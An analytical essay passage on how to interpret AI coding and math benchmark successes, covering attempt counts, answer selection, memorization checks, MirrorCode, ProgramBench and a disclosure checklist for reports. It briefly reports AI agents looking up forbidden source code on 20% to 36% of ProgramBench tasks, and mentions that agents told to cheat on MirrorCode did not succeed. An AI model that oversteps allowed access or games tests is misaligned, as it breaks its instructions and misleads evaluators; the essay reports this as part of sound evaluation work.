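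Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize found that, in that setup, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By this measure, current AI is at least as efficient as people at learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize does not take the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that a benchmark built on Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

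### What matters to a user

Someone who needs an even-number function has little reason to care how it was produced. If two services deliver equally correct programs at the same price and speed on every task a user will ever bring them, the user could switch between them without noticing and would gain nothing by choosing the one with more impressive inner workings.

People's judgments about inner workings can also be unfair. A long-standing complaint is that critics stop calling a machine's achievement intelligent once they understand how it works. In a passage that Block quotes, Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Chollet rejects the complaint about critics but agrees with the user that performance on a task is the right measure if handling that task, as specified, is all that anyone wants from the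 system.

One correct result usually isn't enough, because the user will have other tasks. The outcome-based view is therefore more plausible as a claim about reliable results over a range of tasks than about a single result. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability in this way, requiring a model's average performance to stay well above a baseline despite small changes in the question and the prompt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) adds a budget and, like Cover@tau, a minimum success rate that excludes "lucky guesses". Neither definition requires any particular process inside the model.

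### Three cases

These views differ on whether three systems that all produce a working program have an ability. The first is an exhaustive search that finds the ten-character even-number function within a second. The second is a language model that needs 10,000 samples to solve a harder task. The third is a model that succeeds on its first attempt because it has memorized a solution. None of the sources discusses exactly these cases, so the answers in the table are inferred from their views.

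| What earns credit | Exhaustive search | 10,000 samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for a user | Yes, for very short functions | Yes, if the user can afford it | Yes, until the task changes |
| A rich enough process (Block) | No | Depends on how the model works | No |
| Slowly growing cost (the argument Aaronson reports) | No | Depends on longer tasks | No, if every task needs its own entry |
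| Little search (Newell and Simon) | No | Yes, to a large extent | Yes, on this task |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | No | Depends on its training | No |

Under these views, a system does not have ability or intelligence just because it would succeed with an unlimited budget. Newell and Simon consider only systems with scarce computing resources, and a blind search on a long task would exhaust those resources before the user received a program. Block might grant the search a capacity, but not intelligence. Chollet's formula does not include computing time, so it excludes the search only because of generalization difficulty.

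Users and philosophers disagree about the fast exhaustive search. It finishes so quickly only if someone supplies the word "return", which leaves four characters, `~n%2`, to find. There are about 81 million four-character strings, so a machine that tests 100 million a second can try them all in 0.8 seconds. A user could rely on it for any function that short, and it seems stubborn to deny that this is an ability. The ability is very narrow, since a function with eight characters to find could take two years. The search is also itself a blind generator, so it saves no bits compared with one. Block's chess example doesn't apply, because nobody needs to have thought of `~n%2` beforehand, but his point about simple processes does.

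Knowing when such a search will work is a further ability. In one experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model wrote a solver for a maze game and later added rules for combat and moving patrols. Such a solver may be quite mechanical, but Astra had to work out the game's rules before writing it.

The model that needs 10,000 samples can look lucky or skilled, depending on the standard. Its success rate of 0.01% would fall below any ordinary threshold for capability, and if the tests take a minute to run, 10,000 attempts take a week on one machine. But 10,000 attempts is only 13.3 bits of search, while a random typist would need 909 bits for a solution as long as the Backspace program. The threshold is more useful for deciding whether to use the model, and the reduction in search is more useful for deciding whether the model resembles a random typist.

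A model's chance of success on longer tasks depends partly on the tests. Suppose a model solves a task about once in 10,000 attempts, and a longer task has two parts, each as hard as the original. If the tests check only the finished program, the model needs about 100 million attempts. If each part has its own tests, it needs about 20,000. The same model can therefore seem to have the ability or lack it depending on the tests, which is a reason to attribute the result to the model and the tests together.

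The views differ most on recall. The memorizing model gives the user a correct program immediately and without search, so it does better than the other two systems on both counts. But Block would regard it as an echo, and for Chollet the solution was already in the system, so there was nothing left to generalize. Newell and Simon's view is harder to apply. They welcome stored knowledge as a substitute for search, and they estimate that a chess master recognizes about 50,000 patterns. But a chess pattern helps in many positions the player has never seen, whereas a memorized program may fit only one task.

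Changing the task is a good way to find out which kind of memory a model has. If it returns the even-number function when asked for multiples of four, it was probably repeating a stored answer. A model that handles the change may have stored that version too, but a task with 100 independent yes-or-no variations has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰, and no model has room to store a separate answer for each. Nobody could build Block's machine for the same reason. A model that reliably solves versions picked at random must therefore be doing something other than looking them up.

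## What a reported success on a coding task shows

Step 5 of the monkey argument is that AI successes on verifiable tasks mean little. One way to test this is to compare how likely a reported success would be under each explanation. Suppose that a capable generator passes a task in 30% of its attempts and a nearly blind one in 0.01%. If a system makes one attempt, a pass is 0.3/0.0001, or 3,000, times likelier if the system is the capable generator. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. A reader who had thought the near-blind explanation 100 times likelier should now think the capable one 30 times likelier.

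Suppose instead that the developers report only that their system solved the task at least once in 10,000 attempts. A capable generator was practically certain to do so, but the near-blind one would also do so with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.6 to 1, so the same reader should still prefer the near-blind explanation by about 63 to 1.

| Attempts | Capable generator passes at least once | Near-blind generator passes at least once | Likelihood ratio |
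|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.1% | 972 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 |

The phrase "at least once" also leaves out the number of passes, which would show which generator was used. If 3,000 of the 10,000 attempts passed, the generator can't be near-blind. If exactly one passed, the near-blind generator had a 37% chance of that result, while a generator with a 30% success rate had less than one chance in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of passing so few. With that single pass, the developers could truthfully announce that their system had solved the task, even though their data would be overwhelming evidence that it wasn't the capable generator.

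The rule for selecting an answer matters as much as the number of attempts. A system may write 10,000 programs, pick one using its own tests and submit only that one. The official tests are then run on only one program, and a pass is good evidence about the generator and its selection method together. If the system used the official tests to pick the program, the last row of the table applies. Results can also be selected after the attempts are finished. If a hundred teams each try a near-blind generator once on each of a hundred such tasks, there is a 63% chance that at least one team succeeds, and that team can honestly report that its system passed on the first try.

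Weak tests have a similar effect. If 1% of wrong answers pass, the near-blind generator's pass rate rises from 0.01% to about 1%, and the ratio for a single attempt falls from 3,000 to about 30.

Uniform random typing still can't explain success on programs of ordinary length. Other than ability, the serious explanations are better-informed procedures, such as a weak model given many attempts or a system that has memorized the answer.

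### Rebuilding a program without its source

Long programs are useful for finding those rival explanations, because luck explains so little of the result. The research group Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR and launched it in June 2026. It gives an AI agent an existing program that it can run but not read, along with documentation and some example tests. The agent has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. The 25 target programs include compression tools, interpreters for programming languages and software for biologists.

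Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of them stay hidden until scoring, and the agent can run its code against the rest while it works. Epoch AI explains that the hidden tests catch a program that only stores the expected outputs. Scoring runs on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so a submission that calls the original will fail. Epoch AI told agents to cheat to get a high score, and none succeeded.

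In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on a niche command for editing dates. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so they don't strictly count as solutions, but it seems fair to call them near-perfect, as Epoch AI does.

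Blind luck can't account for this. Fourteen hours is about 50,000 seconds, so an agent that submitted a new program every second would have made fewer than 2¹⁶ attempts, enough for a blind typist to get two characters right. A working version of only 1,000 characters would take about 6,570 bits of search. The hidden tests are also demanding. If gotree had the average share of them, it had about 680, and a program with a 1% chance of failing each test would fail about seven on average.

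Since these were the best-scoring versions, the result doesn't show how reliably Opus 4.7 can rebuild gotree.

At launch, Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the most complex programs. The current leaderboard uses a harder selection, so its scores aren't comparable with the 56% figure. It drops the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones, which agents must generally write in both Go and Ada, a much rarer language, for a total of 30 tasks. A model gets three runs at each task, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per run, and its score is its average rate of passing every test. A model that solves a task in one of three runs therefore gets a third of the credit, whereas counting tasks solved at least once would give it full credit.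 The seven-day limit also rules out runs like one in the original study that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

### How much the tests contribute

The hidden tests make it unlikely that the agent merely fitted its program to the visible ones. The visible tests still help a great deal, because the agent can rebuild one of the more than 40 commands, see its tests pass and move on, without having to get the entire program right in a single attempt. A reader of *The Epoch Brief* objected that most of the targets are collections of standard functions with little architecture, which language models have seen many times. This helps explain why the tasks suit these models. It is a reason to describe the ability narrowly, but not to deny it, since rebuilding forty documented commands is work an engineer would expect to be paid for.

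A February 2026 project relied even more heavily on tests to guide the work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how he had 16 agents at Anthropic write a compiler for the C programming language. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents wrote 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 for every line of the finished program, so they evidently did a lot of reasoning and rewriting that doesn't appear in it.

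The agents struggled to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it was one giant task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. If it failed, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed down the fault. This replaced a single pass or fail with many smaller ones, so each agent could work on a different bug. A partial score helps a search in a similar way when the parts of a program contribute to the score separately.

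Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests, the environment and the feedback. He also specified parts of the compiler's design. The finished program is therefore evidence about Claude combined with an expert's test setup, and neither should get all the credit. Carlini used the same project to test earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. He may have improved the tests between models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the model clearly mattered.

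*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) shows approximately what happens when agents can't see any of the tests. In this benchmark too, agents must rebuild programs they can run but not read. The 200 targets range from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | about two thirds | none |
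| Amount Opus 4.7 spent | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per task on average |
| Opus 4.7's rate of passing every test, at launch | 56% | 0% |

None of the nine models in the study passed every test on any target. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the targets. The limits of six hours and 1,000 steps hardly mattered, since the agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs. Presumably they thought they had finished, and they saw no failing test that showed otherwise.

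The scoring rule is also very strict. The median target has 770 tests, and a program with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each one would pass them all only 46% of the time. The targets and budgets differ too, so the table can't isolate the effect of the visible tests. It does show that asking whether Opus 4.7 "can rebuild programs" makes little sense without naming the conditions.

### Whether ProgramBench's tasks are possible

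A score of zero is informative only if success was possible. Yang and colleagues argue that it was, because every test checks behavior that an agent could observe by running the original program. They also report that an audit found no tests of undocumented commands.

The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives a counterexample. It reports that the tests for one target, the biological sequence analysis tool seqtk, use two commands, including `kfreq`, that are missing from the documentation the agent receives. If this is right, the audit missed at least one case. The post compares such a command to a back door that opens only for a secret string, but says this makes a task incredibly hard, not literally impossible.

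Random typing might even help in this case, because there are about 11.9 million strings of five lowercase letters, and a script that tried a thousand a second would reach `kfreq` within 3.3 hours. The agent would still have to work out what the command does. A model that remembered seqtk from its training data could try `kfreq` at once, so passing those tests would be better evidence of memory than of skill, as with the `edit_only` parameter in SWE-bench.

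One bad target doesn't make the other 199 impossible, and the post's title question should probably be answered target by target. A commenter's complaint that there is no human baseline applies more widely. Yang and colleagues guess that an average target would take a person or a team days to months, but they ran no formal study of people. If skilled programmers also failed at least one test on every target, the models' score of zero would be weak evidence of how they compare with people. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a partial fix, with 50 new tasks that have passed further checks for fairness, duplicate tests and ways to cheat.

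### Memorized source code

Memorization is a more serious alternative explanation than luck for the success of all these projects. The MirrorCode targets are open-source, and a model has probably seen many of them in training. Carlini calls his compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access, but GCC's source code has been public for decades, and Claude could still use what it had learned from the internet in training.

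Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on programs that did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models succeeded mainly by recall. This pattern is reassuring but not conclusive, because famous programs may be both easier to memorize and harder to rebuild, and the screen may have missed some memorization. Epoch AI says that memorization may have contributed to the successes.

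As another check, Yang and colleagues made agents write in a different language from the original, which should stop a model from reciting the source line by line. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and hardly changed for the rest. The falls could mean that the Opus models had been relying on memory, or just that the original language suited the task. The rises are hard to explain by memory. Yang and colleagues point out that the rule pushed models toward Python, which may have suited them better than the original language.

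Changing the language is a weak check because a model can remember how a program works without remembering its text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) call this "functional memorization" in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. A search for copied passages would miss it, because two programs can do the same thing and share hardly any text.

Vetto makes the opposite point, that a model may be unable to retrieve a program it has seen. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to produce A when asked about B. Likewise, a model that has read a program's source code might be unable to recall it from the program's behavior. This is plausible for an obscure utility, but less so for a program whose help screen gives its name.

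Testing models on private code avoids most of this problem. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from companies' own codebases, whose solutions aren't on the public internet. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 with the coding tool Claude Code, solved 38.8%. The benchmark's 640 runs covered eight combinations of model and tool, with eight runs per task for each combination, so the best system succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs. Ten tasks from a single vendor can't support a precise estimate, but these results make it very unlikely that current models succeed on real code only by remembering the solution.

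### Proofs that nobody could have remembered

A model can't recall the solution to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody has published one. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version appeared on November 25. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that outside computer checks confirmed the result and the shorter version.

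With a checker this reliable, the number of attempts has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, and there are no visible tests to fit. The remaining question is who deserves the credit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore strong evidence about what a mathematician and Claude can do together, but weaker evidence about what Claude would have done alone.

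One famous proof also doesn't show how many other problems the same system failed to solve. That number is known for an earlier set of results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

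The model made headway on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9%. A near-blind generator with a 0.01% success rate would be expected to solve 0.4 of the 4,000, and it would need about 3.7 million problems to reach 372. Because the total was reported, a skeptic can't explain the result by supposing that OpenAI tried millions of problems.

The number of successes is somewhat uncertain. The 9% figure counts "solutions or progress", so the rate of complete solutions is lower. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's post *and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). For the rest, readers have to rely on the written argument. A single prompt can also involve a lot of search, as o3's attempts at the olympiad problems did.

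### What a report should state

These cases suggest a short list of things that anyone announcing a success on a coding task should disclose:

1. The number of attempts on each task and how many passed, including on the tasks where none did. From these counts a reader can work out pass@k, Cover@tau or a likelihood ratio.
2. Who or what chose the reported answer. A program that the system picked for itself is better evidence than one that the official tests picked from thousands.
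3. What the system could use while it worked, including tests, a reference program and the internet. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told agents not to look up the source code, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models they tried.
4. The cost in money, computing and human work. A person who spends two weeks designing tests has contributed to the result even without writing a line of the program.
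5. The score of a guesser or a simple search under the same tests. For a large program, even a do-nothing baseline helps. A trivially wrong program passed 18.5% of ProgramBench's generated tests before Yang and colleagues added quality checks and 3.7% afterward, and they then removed the tests it still passed.
6. A check for memorization, such as private code, a changed version of the task or a screen like Epoch AI's, with results for each task.

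It also helps to know which model did the work, because an accurate score may belong to a different model from the one named. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't readily tell whether they were measuring Fable 5 or a lesser model under the same name. On ProgramBench, Fable 5's fallback rate was 100%.

A developer can publish most of this in a paragraph, though the baseline and the memorization check take more work.

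### Work without an oracle

A generator that passes 30% of the time will almost certainly produce a working program within ten attempts, and an oracle can pick it out. Without an oracle, the user has ten programs, of which about three work, and can't reliably tell which. Single-attempt success is therefore a much better guide to performance on work without an oracle than success within many attempts. A system that needs 10,000 samples may be very valuable to a mathematician with a proof checker but useless to someone who has to read every answer.

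Even a good single-attempt rate may not carry over to other work, because tasks with an oracle tend to be unusually well specified. In MirrorCode, the model can settle any question about what the new program should do by running the original. An engineer designing a product has no such reference. Tests can also leave out things that people care about, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed. Similarly, the output of Carlini's compiler runs less efficiently than GCC's with all optimizations off, and he rates the compiler's own source code well below what an expert would write.

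Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is meant to grade some of these missing qualities. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. On the previous version of its benchmark, six leading models scored between 47.0% and 54.6%. On the new one, which has larger tasks and stricter standards, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while the other four scored below 30%. The similar scores on the earlier version evidently hid large differences between the models. These are a vendor's own figures. The benchmark still has a grader, but the models can't use it to search for an answer.

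Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, so strong benchmark results don't yet guarantee acceptable work in an ordinary office. An oracle could check some of that work, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a correct result and write the tests, which took most of Carlini's own effort.
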